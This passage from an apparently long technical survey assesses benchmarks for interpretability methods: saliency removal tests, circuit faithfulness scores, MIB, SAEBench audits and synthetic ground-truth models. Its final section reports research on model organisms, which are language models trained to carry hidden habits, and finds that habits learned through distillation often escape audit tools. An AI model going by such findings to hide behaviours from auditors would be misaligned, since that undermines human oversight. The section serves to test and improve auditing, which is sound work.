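$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big),$$

averaged over all images, where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals. If the class score starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.6 and then 0.3, the result is 0.3. A high value suggests that the map found pixels the network depends on. The tester can also start with the lowest-ranked pixels, in which case a good map gives a low value.

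A removed pixel has to be replaced with something. A photograph with grey or randomly coloured dots is unlike anything in the training data, so the class score may fall because of the dots themselves, even if the removed pixels carried no information the network used.

Hooker and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with a procedure called Remove and Retrain (ROAR). The tester removes the top-ranked pixels from every training image and trains a new network on the result. If the new network is much less accurate, the missing pixels were informative. ROAR takes a lot of computing, and it scores a method as a whole, so it can't assess an individual map. Retraining can also give a bad score to a method that is right about the original network. Suppose a network recognizes birds by the beak alone, and the method's maps correctly highlight the beak. A new network trained on birds without beaks could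 learn to use the tail and stay accurate, which would count against the method.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined removal tests that do not retrain the model. They trained a small network on photographs of ten kinds of object and scored maps from four saliency methods, plus an edge detector as a baseline. They replaced pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

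With the top-ranked pixels removed first, input times gradient scored best when the average colour replaced them, while SHAP, another popular method, scored best when random colours did. With the lowest-ranked pixels removed first, the order of the methods reversed, and the edge detector was one of the two best. An edge detector gives low scores to flat patches of colour, and painting over a flat patch removes little that helps the network recognize an object.

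The rankings also varied between images. On a scale from 0 (random rankings) to 1 (a metric ranks the methods identically on every image), the highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Without the edge detector, which was easier to rank consistently, the highest value was 0.37. So even a method that ranks first on average may not give the best map for a particular patient's scan.

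Some of this variation probably comes from the images themselves. For SHAP, the scores from removing the top pixels first and from removing the bottom pixels first had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A high score is good in one test and bad in the other, so SHAP's map tended to do well on one test for the same images where it did badly on the other. This is likely because the network's confidence on some images drops sharply no matter which pixels are removed.

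Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one dataset, and they present their results as an illustration that these metrics *can* be unreliable. Even so, a choice as minor as the replacement colour changed which method ranked first.

### Circuit scores and the choice of ablation

A faithfulness score for a circuit comes from a removal test inside the model. The researcher disables, or ablates, everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour remains. The normalized score is

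$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. The measure $m$ is usually the logit difference, which is how strongly the model favours the correct answer over a particular wrong one.

Suppose $m$ is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 1 with everything ablated. The normalized score is 2/3, or about 67%. An older formula divides 3 by 4 and gives 75%, because it also counts the preference that remains when everything is ablated. Either score can exceed 100% if the ablation removes components that were working against the correct answer.

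These numbers also depend on how the researcher ablates. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices:

- the size of the components, from whole layers down to single neurons
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them, or whole paths
- what to put in place of the original activations
- whether to ablate every token position or only some
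- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in an altered one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier works, and no two had made the same six choices.

The main example is a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model, for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the correct continuation is "Mary". Replacing the ablated activations with zeros removes all the information they carried, including information about grammar, and may put the model in a state that no real sentence produces. Replacing them with their averages over similar sentences removes only the information about particular names and keeps whatever the sentences have in common. The circuit then only has to choose the right name, whereas with zeros it has to produce the whole behaviour.

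Miller and colleagues found that scores were highly sensitive to such choices, and concluded that the scores reflect the researcher's method as well as the circuit. Two circuits with scores of 80% and 90% can't be ranked unless the researchers used the same ablation method for both.

### MIB

One way to make scores comparable is to fix these choices for everyone. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) does this with a benchmark that has two tracks, each with a public leaderboard and a private test set.

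The circuit track tests methods that search for circuits. It ablates components by activation patching, with values from a second prompt that the benchmark fixes in advance. Each method proposes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and gets two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $k$ is the share of connections in the circuit. A high CPR means that the method finds components that help with the task. A CMD near zero means that its circuits behave like the full model, including any parts that hurt performance.

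The other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a variable from a proposed algorithm, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Most of its scores are interchange-intervention accuracies, the usual measure in causal abstraction.

The four tasks are completing sentences like the one about Mary, doing arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, and a small model trained to contain a known circuit.

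The best method overall on the circuit track was a version of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each connection instead of ablating them one by one. Methods that selected whole components did worse than those that selected connections. On the other track, distributed alignment search did best. It learns directions in the activations, using the proposed algorithm as a guide. Sparse autoencoder latents were no better than the activations' ordinary dimensions. For example, in finding where Gemma stored the answer to easy science questions, average accuracy was 88% for distributed alignment search, 82% for ordinary dimensions and 70% for latents. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that distributed alignment search had an advantage, since no other method used the algorithm to build its features.

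Fixing the ablation makes the scores comparable, but it doesn't answer Miller's objection that a different ablation sets a different task. On the GPT-2 name task, edge attribution patching did better when it searched with the same kind of ablation as the benchmark (a CMD of 0.03) than with average activations (0.29). On the model with a known circuit, the version with average activations did better, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.73, where 1 means that the method ranked every true connection above every false one. The overall winner scored 0.71. This is only one small model, but it suggests that a method can do well on the leaderboard partly because its search resembles the scoring.

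The main table of CMD scores gives one number per method, model and task, with no measure of spread, so a reader can't tell whether 0.02 is reliably better than 0.03. The circuit track includes random circuits as a control. The paper describes information flow routes, a method that doesn't use ablation, as significantly better than random, but the method's CMD was worse than random in three of 11 comparisons.

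The variable track compares five methods on trained models, which doesn't show whether they would also find the proposed algorithm in a random network. It also leaves out prompts that the model gets wrong, so its scores don't describe the model's mistakes. The best method averaged only about 55% accuracy on the carried 1, which could mean either that the methods failed to find it or that the models don't add that way.

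### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, is the most widely used benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin, who also co-authored SAEBench, audited the six scores meant to reflect an autoencoder's overall quality.

| Score | How it works |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Predicts a label, such as a text's language, from the few most useful latents, on five datasets |
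| sae-probes | Does the same on 113 datasets, with more careful tuning of the probe |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Trains a probe for profession on data where profession and gender always coincide, switches off the latents most associated with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switches off the latents that matter most to one class, such as a profession, and compares the damage to that class's probe with the damage to the others |
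| Auto-interpretability | Tests whether a language model can predict a latent's activity from a written description |
| RAVEL | Edits latents to change one fact about something, such as a city's country, without changing other facts |

RAVEL has three scores. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, and the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same. The disentangle score is the average of the two in the audit's figures, although the audit's appendix describes isolation as the combined score.

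The suite also tests separately for feature absorption, so at least one known failure has its own score. A reader who sees only an overall quality score would still miss that failure.

### The same autoencoder, scored five times

Chanin first measured reseed noise by scoring the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. It had about 65,000 latents and came from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, he calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is significant at the 5% level:

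$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s.$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The value of $t$, about 2.78, accounts for estimating the noise from only five runs.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
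| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Suppose a researcher scores a new autoencoder once and gets a RAVEL cause score of 0.726. This is 0.05 higher than the mean for the Gemma Scope autoencoder, which the researcher also scored once. The standard deviation is 0.019, so the threshold for claiming an improvement is $3.93 \times 0.019 \approx 0.075$. The researcher can't claim one here, because two equally good autoencoders could easily differ by 0.05.

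The researcher could score each autoencoder $S$ times and compare the averages. The threshold then becomes

$$t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}.$$

With three runs each, this is about $2.27s$, or 0.043, and a gain of 0.05 would be large enough. (The audit gives the multiplier for three runs as 1.6, which doesn't follow from its own formula and would let through differences that are too small.)

Even then, the researcher should check the isolation score. Across runs, the cause and isolation scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.001. It would be about 0.013 if their noise were independent. So when one score rises between runs, the other falls by almost the same amount. A higher cause score may only mean that the edit was more aggressive and also changed facts it should have left alone.

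The threshold doesn't carry over to other autoencoders. For a smaller one trained on the same layer of the same model, the standard deviation of the cause score was 0.008, which gives a threshold of about 0.031, so a gain of 0.05 would pass with a single run each. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the noise, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. Researchers should measure the noise on their own autoencoder, which takes more scoring runs but no retraining.

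A score difference that passes the threshold is too large to be scoring noise, but it could still come from randomness in training. Chanin trained four variants of one type of autoencoder, three times each. On the RAVEL cause score, a different variant came first in each round of training. Only seven of the 34 measures he examined reliably distinguished the variants. Four measured reconstruction, and the other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL disentangle. The variants were deliberately similar, but many of the autoencoders that researchers compare in practice are similar too.

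### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also trained four quite different autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them throughout training. With 500 latents switched off, SCR and TPP both declined as training went on. At the usual setting of 10 latents, SCR still declined for two of the four. Taken at face value, these declines would mean that training made the autoencoders worse.

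That conclusion could be right, because training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and an autoencoder could get better at this while getting worse at something else. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Letting more latents be active at once improved reconstruction, but it made rarely active latents less likely to stay active when the text was reworded. On average, that probability fell from 0.645 to 0.497. None of the six SAEBench scores measures this. A falling score is therefore a reason to suspect the score, but only a case with a known answer can show that it is wrong.

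For this, Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 autoencoders on them, each with room for about a quarter of the features, and measured how closely their directions matched the true ones. A good benchmark score should rise with the match. These are the Spearman correlations for SCR and TPP:

| Score | 10 latents | 100 latents | 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
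| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, features the autoencoder had room for | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features it had no room for | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

TPP scores with 10 latents were unrelated to autoencoder quality, and they tracked quality better on features that the autoencoders weren't expected to represent. SCR looks acceptable with 10 latents, but a perfect autoencoder that Chanin built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. This is stronger evidence than the decline during training, because the perfect autoencoder can't have been worse than the trained ones. On altered versions of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though he ran each version with only one seed.

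Sparse probing did better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on features the autoencoders had the capacity to represent. But almost every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 on the easiest version with 16 latents, so that version couldn't distinguish good autoencoders from better ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six scores.

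### A failure that the more reliable scores miss

Another experiment in the audit complicates this advice. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real autoencoder, so that each latent was active at the same times as before but had another latent's direction. Anyone who used the shuffled autoencoder to edit the model would push in meaningless directions.

| Autoencoder | sae-probes | Auto-interpretability | SCR | TPP | RAVEL disentangle |
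|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.881 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.290 |

The sae-probes and auto-interpretability scores didn't change, because they depend only on when the latents are active. Ordinary sparse probing missed the problem for the same reason. SCR and RAVEL clearly detected it. Chanin counts TPP as detecting it too, but the original autoencoder's TPP scores had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs, so the fall is within the noise by his own formula.

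If a researcher follows the advice to drop SCR and TPP, RAVEL is the only one of the six scores left that checks the directions. Reconstruction error would reveal a shuffled decoder, but it's a weak test of whether the directions mean anything. sae-probes is a reasonable way to test whether certain latents detect a concept, but testing whether they can be used to *control* the concept requires changing the model's activations.

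### How much the auto-interpretability pipeline matters

Chanin found little reseed noise in auto-interpretability scores, but he kept the rest of the pipeline at its default settings. Other researchers may use different texts or a different language model. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of four such choices: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the language model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. They used autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and scored the descriptions in four ways:

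- *Simulation* asks a language model to predict how active the latent is on each token.
- *Detection* asks it which passages activate the latent.
- *Fuzzing* asks it whether marked tokens fit the description.
- *Purity* measures whether the latent's strongest activations fall on passages that match the description.

For all four scores, the pipeline choices together explained more of the variance than the type of autoencoder did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone explained 59% and the type of autoencoder less than 7%. For detection on Apertus, the collection of texts explained 50% and the type of autoencoder 11%.

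They also calculated how consistently individual latents scored, using the intraclass correlation

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is how much the same latent's score varies when the pipeline changes. If these are 0.01 and 0.03, the ICC is 0.25, which counts as poor. When only the wording of the descriptions changed, simulation and detection had ICCs above 0.8. With a new random draw, the ICC for detection fell to 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus, and the ICC for simulation was slightly below zero. Except with fuzzing, the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two random selections would.

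This need not contradict the low noise in Chanin's audit, because the two studies measured different things. An autoencoder's overall score averages over hundreds of latents, so most of the random errors cancel out, but they still matter to someone who picks the ten best-described latents to steer a model. Changing the text collection can also shift the average itself. For simulation on Pythia, the average ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across collections, a gap that a reader comparing two papers might wrongly attribute to the autoencoders.

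The percentages can't be assumed to hold for auto-interpretability in general, because they depend on how different the options were. For example, one of the four text collections was computer code, and three similar types of autoencoder would explain less variance than three very different ones. But the rankings were no more stable between two collections of general web text, so the code can't fully explain the instability. Van der Ben and colleagues note that they tested only one layer of each model and one scoring model, and they don't claim the result holds more widely.

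They recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws before comparing autoencoders. An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) below 0.5 means the scores are unreliable, and the top latents should overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance. The check requires no training, so there is little reason to skip it.

### Running the suites on a new architecture

Most of these tests can run on another transformer language model with modest changes. For other architectures and kinds of data, the amount of work depends on what each test assumes:

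| Test | What it needs | What a new setting may require |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel removal | Parts of the input that the tester can overwrite | A neutral replacement, which may not exist for a molecule or a sound |
| MIB, circuits | Paired prompts and a list of the model's components and connections | A new list, and tasks that the model can do |
| MIB, variables | A proposed algorithm and places to look for its variables | A new algorithm for each new task |
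| Sparse probing and sae-probes | Activations and labelled texts | Nothing for text, new labels for other data |
| Auto-interpretability | Examples that a language model can read | A way to show it audio, proteins or other data |
| RAVEL | Facts that the model knows, with suitable prompts | New facts and prompts |

Even among language models, MIB could not be applied in full to every model. On the circuit track, Mueller and colleagues ran the arithmetic task on Llama but not on Gemma or Qwen, which split numbers into separate digits. They tested GPT-2 only on the name task, because it got no more than 10% right on any of the others. Two of the search methods also needed too much compute to run on the larger models.

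Chanin measured similar patterns of noise in SAEBench scores on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, but couldn't include RAVEL because SAEBench's version works only with Gemma 2 2B. If a researcher works on any other model and drops SCR and TPP, the remaining scores, out of the six, therefore don't check the directions.

Adapting RAVEL may not be enough either. Its disentangle version gives about 0.5 to an edit that does nothing, as does the causal-editing score that Korznikov and colleagues used. In one set of results in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), every autoencoder scored between 0.488 and 0.496. None of the edits seems to have worked well, so these scores can't show which autoencoder is better.

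According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), SAEBench comes with 252 autoencoders of seven types, but only for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Anyone working on another model has to train baseline autoencoders to compare with the new one.

A good result on one model can also disappear on the next, so a leaderboard that lists only one model can be misleading. Huang and colleagues developed a training method that makes rarely active latents more stable when someone rewords the text. On GPT-2, it raised their stability by 12.3 percentage points on the texts used to choose the settings and by 8.8 points on new texts. The gain was only 1.7 points on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and on Gemma 2 9B stability fell by 0.8 points.

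### Whether users follow the audits

The audit of SAEBench appeared in May 2026, and papers released since then still use the two scores it rejected, SCR and TPP. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) states that a higher TPP score means a better autoencoder. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) computes both scores, with up to 100 latents switched off. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* also reports both, and its results show the pattern Chanin warned about. For one autoencoder, SCR fell from 0.120 after training on 5 million tokens to −0.154 after 500 million, while the auto-interpretability score rose from 0.687 to 0.763.

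Other papers use the more reliable tests. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results on RAVEL and on probing with the 113 datasets, and gives the spread over five training seeds. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) runs sparse probing on both SAEBench's original datasets and the 113. Its new autoencoders beat the available baselines on the original datasets but only marginally on the 113, and the paper reports that the gains don't fully transfer.

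These papers are too few to show how common either practice is. Some of the experiments may predate the audit, and researchers who use better tests may have chosen them for reasons unrelated to it. At least one paper claims no more than its scores can support. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares a new autoencoder with the one it was fine-tuned from and finds that their probing scores differ by at most 0.3 percentage points on any task. The paper notes that this is about as large as the noise between seeds, and does not claim that the new autoencoder is more interpretable.

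## Testing methods on models whose workings are known

Chanin could tell that one of SAEBench's scores ranked autoencoders incorrectly only because he had built the activations from features he already knew. On an ordinary language model, the same ranking would have seemed correct.

Researchers have several ways to establish the right answer before they test an interpretability method. Depending on which they use, they may know the model's whole computation or only one thing that it does. The models they know most about tend to be the least like the models people want to explain.

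### Cues planted in images

The simplest approach is to plant a visual cue in the training data. Suppose a researcher stamps a small red square in the corner of every training photograph of a boat, and on no other photographs. A network trained on these photographs will probably learn to use the square to identify boats. If it does, a saliency map for "boat" should highlight the square. The researcher can score the map by the share of its total saliency that falls inside the square. If the square covers 2% of the image, a random map would score about 2%.

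But the researcher controls only the data, not what the network learns from it, which is why the benchmark that planted house shapes in graphs went wrong. So the researcher should first stamp the square on photographs of cars and remove it from photographs of boats. If the network classifies nearly every car as a boat and misses nearly every boat, it relies on the square. If it still recognizes most of the boats, it has also learned what boats look like, and a map that highlights both the square and the hull may be correct.

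A bright square also has sharp edges, so an edge detector might do well on this test. To check for this, the researcher can train another network on photographs where half of every class has the square. The square then no longer predicts the class, and a map that still highlights it is probably responding to its appearance. Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs, where the label depended on the espresso, used a similar planted cue.

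### Programs compiled into weights

A researcher who plants a cue knows what the network responds to, but not how it gets from the cue to the answer. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the network is never trained. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do. Examples include programs that count tokens, sort a list and check whether parentheses balance.

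One of the example programs computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input "x a x x", it gives 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. In the compiled model, one layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. A circuit search should return these two components and the connection between them. A probe for "is this letter an x?" would succeed on the model's input, before the layer that computes the marks. This shows that a probe can find information at a point where the model hasn't computed it.

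Compiled models are unusually tidy because each variable gets its own directions in the activations. Trained models seem to pack in more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Lindner and colleagues imitated this by learning a compressed version of the activations that still ran the program correctly. They acknowledge that compiled models are still limited in realism and expressiveness, and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way. Writing the programs by hand is also slow, so *TracrBench* proposes using language models to generate them.

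### Networks trained to contain a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, combined a known program with trained weights. They start from a Tracr program and assign each of its variables to a component of a new network. They then train the network on the kind of swap used to test causal abstraction, until copying a component's activation from another run changes the network's answer in the same way that swapping the matching variable changes the program's.

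In the program that counts x's, the two inputs might be "x a x" and "a a x". The marks for the first input are 1, 0, 1, so the answer is 2/3. If the researcher swaps in the marks from the second input, which are 0, 0, 1, the answer should become 1/3. Training also swaps components that hold no variable, and teaches the network to keep the same answer when it does.

Gupta and colleagues trained every network until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation input. They built 85 networks from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of GPT-2's circuit for the sentence about John and Mary. This last network has 24 attention heads, while GPT-2 Small has 144.

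The training also leaves *InterpBench* networks with few, if any, of the backup pathways that make real circuits hard to study. If another pathway still carried the original value after a swap, the answer wouldn't change as the program predicts. A search method that overlooks backups could therefore get a perfect score on all 86 networks and still miss part of a circuit in GPT-2.

The answer key isn't exact either. For programs that output a number, a swap that changes the output by less than 0.05 counts as having no effect. A method would therefore be penalized for reporting a component with a real effect of 0.04.

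### Activations made from a known dictionary

To test a sparse autoencoder, a researcher doesn't need a whole model, only activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate these from 16,384 features, each of which is a direction $d_i$ in 768 dimensions. An activation is the sum

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b,$$

where $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, usually zero, and $b$ is a constant. About 34 features are active at a time.

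Some features are far more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Most features belong to trees, which imitate hierarchies such as "golden retriever", "dog" and "animal". A feature can be active only when its parent is, and two children of the same parent are never active together. The recommended autoencoders have 4,096 latents, which is fewer than the number of features, because a real autoencoder probably also has fewer latents than the language model has features. Each takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on one high-end graphics card.

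Chanin and Garriga-Alonso know every feature, so they can check whether a latent points in the right direction and is active at the right times. They measure the timing with F1, which is high only if a latent is active for most of its feature's appearances and rarely at other times. The best autoencoders reached about 0.88. Supervised probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained most of the information needed to detect these features.

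Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also discovered a previously undocumented failure in Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. These autoencoders reconstructed the activations better than any other type but were poor at finding the true features. When the same features were represented in fewer dimensions, the autoencoders explained more of the variance but matched the features less well, apparently because they had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between directions. On a language model, where the true features are unknown, a researcher would have seen only the improved reconstruction.

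### What a reconstruction score hides

Korznikov and colleagues, who also built the frozen baselines for autoencoders, ran a simpler synthetic experiment. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features. To make each data point, they switched each feature on independently with some probability, gave the active ones random strengths and added them up. On average, 20 features were active. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents, enough to represent every feature, and a target of 20 active latents, which matched the true sparsity.

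They compared four architectures:

- *TopK* keeps the $k$ strongest latents for each input.
- *BatchTopK* keeps the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, so some inputs get more than $k$ and others fewer.
- *JumpReLU* learns an activation threshold for each latent.
- *Matryoshka* trains nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself.

In the more realistic version of the experiment, the most common features were active in about one in 16 inputs and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four architectures had similar reconstruction scores, with an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%.

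In the other version, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka still had an explained variance of about 0.67, but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

Unequal frequencies explain part of the gap between reconstruction and recovery. With the probabilities in the first version, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an autoencoder can reconstruct much of the activations by learning only those features. Korznikov and colleagues found that the autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most common features. But unequal frequencies can't explain the gap in the version where all features were equally common. With so many directions in only 100 dimensions, there are probably many combinations of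 about 20 directions that approximate the same activation, and most of them use the wrong directions.

It's less clear why TopK did so well. The true number of active features varies across inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so BatchTopK's flexibility looks like an advantage. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves training less room to settle on an alternative solution, but they don't test this.

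### Does failure in an easy case count?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend testing on sums of random vectors, which nobody wants to interpret for their own sake, by calling their benchmark a lower bound. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that concepts are directions that add up. If an architecture fails when this is true by construction, it is unlikely to work on a language model, where it may be false. Success would prove much less, because real activations may have complications that nobody thought to include. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder than their own data, where the features are independent.

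This reply works only if the artificial case is easier in every way that matters. Korznikov's data is easier in some ways, but it is also very crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one for every 23 in SynthSAEBench. For random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature's closest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.36. In SynthSAEBench the figure is 0.15, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would need about a billion features to reach even that level. An architecture could therefore fail on Korznikov's data because of crowding that a real model doesn't have.

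TopK's 99.9% is a good answer to part of this worry, because it proves that the equal-frequency version was solvable. The other three architectures failed at something that was possible. But it's harder to say what follows for other data. Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four architectures on SynthSAEBench, with these results:

| Architecture | Explained variance, $k = 20$ | Feature recovery, $k = 20$ | Explained variance, $k = 100$ | Feature recovery, $k = 100$ |
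|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Recovery here is the average cosine similarity between true and learned features. TopK was again the best. Ranking the architectures by reconstruction gave almost the correct order this time, but an explained variance of 0.89 corresponded to a recovery of only 0.49.

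Matryoshka came last in all four columns, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who didn't test plain TopK, found it the best of their five architectures at recovering features on the same benchmark. The two teams calculated recovery differently, and Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own experiment. Neither 20 nor 100 active latents matches the true average of 34. Whatever the reason, Matryoshka's failure seems to be due to the particular training setup and score as much as to the architecture. Someone who had treated it as a lower bound would have rejected the architecture that performed best in the other team's tests.

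Korznikov and colleagues then trained TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, where the frozen baselines stayed competitive with full training, as they had for the other architectures. They conclude that TopK's superior recovery is an artifact of the simplified data. That may be true, but this experiment can't establish it. If, as they argue, the usual metrics can't show whether an autoencoder has found a language model's features, they also can't show whether TopK found more of them than BatchTopK did.

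The lower-bound argument is therefore stronger against a score than against an architecture. One clear case of good reconstruction with poor recovery refutes the claim that good reconstruction guarantees recovery. To reject an architecture, a researcher would need to see it fail under several reasonable settings, on data no harder than real data.

### Starting from a real model

Researchers can also make a toy experiment relevant by first finding the failure in a trained model. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied how GPT-2 Small completes the sentences about John and Mary. They described each sentence by the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. They used these attributes to compute a dictionary of features, then checked that the dictionary could reconstruct the activations,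 be used to change the model's answer, and be interpreted. This gave them a reference for judging sparse autoencoders on a model whose workings nobody had designed by hand.

The autoencoders found interpretable features but were worse than the reference at controlling the model. When two attributes both mattered, autoencoders trained only on sentences of this kind tended to learn only the one with the slightly larger magnitude. They also split attributes with two values into many latents that had no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues then reproduced both problems in toy models, which is better evidence that the toy models are relevant than if the problems had appeared only there.

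The researchers acknowledge that the reference doesn't include every correct answer, because a dictionary might describe the same computation in concepts that nobody thought to label. They therefore test control by measuring only how few features someone has to change to edit the model's answer, regardless of what those features mean.

### Language models trained to hide a behaviour

Safety researchers want tools that can uncover behaviours a language model doesn't show in ordinary use. To test such a tool, they train a model to have a particular behaviour and check whether the tool reveals it. They call the trained model a *model organism*. They know which behaviour they trained into it but not how the model produces it, because training determines which weights are involved.

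Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, investigated how much the outcome depends on the training method. They used three harmless habits: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts. They trained 61 models, based on two small language models with about a billion parameters each, in seven ways:

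- on example conversations that show the habit, with or without an equal amount of unrelated data
- on documents that work the habit in indirectly, such as news articles and advertisements, with or without unrelated data
- on pairs of answers, where the model learns to prefer the one with the habit (direct preference optimization, or DPO), with or without unrelated data
- by working the habit into the preference data of an ordinary training pipeline and running that stage again.

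They also trained 96 "students" from the other base model, using conversations generated by a model that already had the habit. A model that shows its habit more often might be easier to catch, so they adjusted the training until models with the same habit showed it about equally often when a prompt called for it. Nearly all had rates within six percentage points of that of the model from the rerun pipeline.

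One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator who used it without knowing the habit identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in students of such models. The rate was 5.6% for students whose teacher had learned by DPO. The models from the rerun pipeline were also among the hardest to interpret with this tool and with another that steers the model's output.

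It was otherwise difficult to predict which model's habit would be easy to detect, because the ranking of training methods changed with the habit, the tool and the base model. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, mixing in unrelated data substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four, whereas earlier research had found that mixing reliably made a habit harder to detect. Shuffling the order of the training data hardly mattered, but Szablewski and colleagues checked this only for the cake facts, which the tools were generally bad at finding. They also tried sparse autoencoders but got too little signal to include them in the main results.

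A low score in this study doesn't necessarily mean that the tool misread the model, because the oracle examined activations from prompts unrelated to the habit. A model trained intensively on cake facts may carry traces of cake into every conversation, and the tool can detect them. If a student has no such traces while it discusses tax law, an accurate tool should report nothing about cake. Szablewski and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the students may lack the signature that unnatural training data leaves. High scores on the usual model organisms may then partly measure how clumsily those models were trained, and may overstate how well a tool would work for an auditor whose target acquired its habit through ordinary training.

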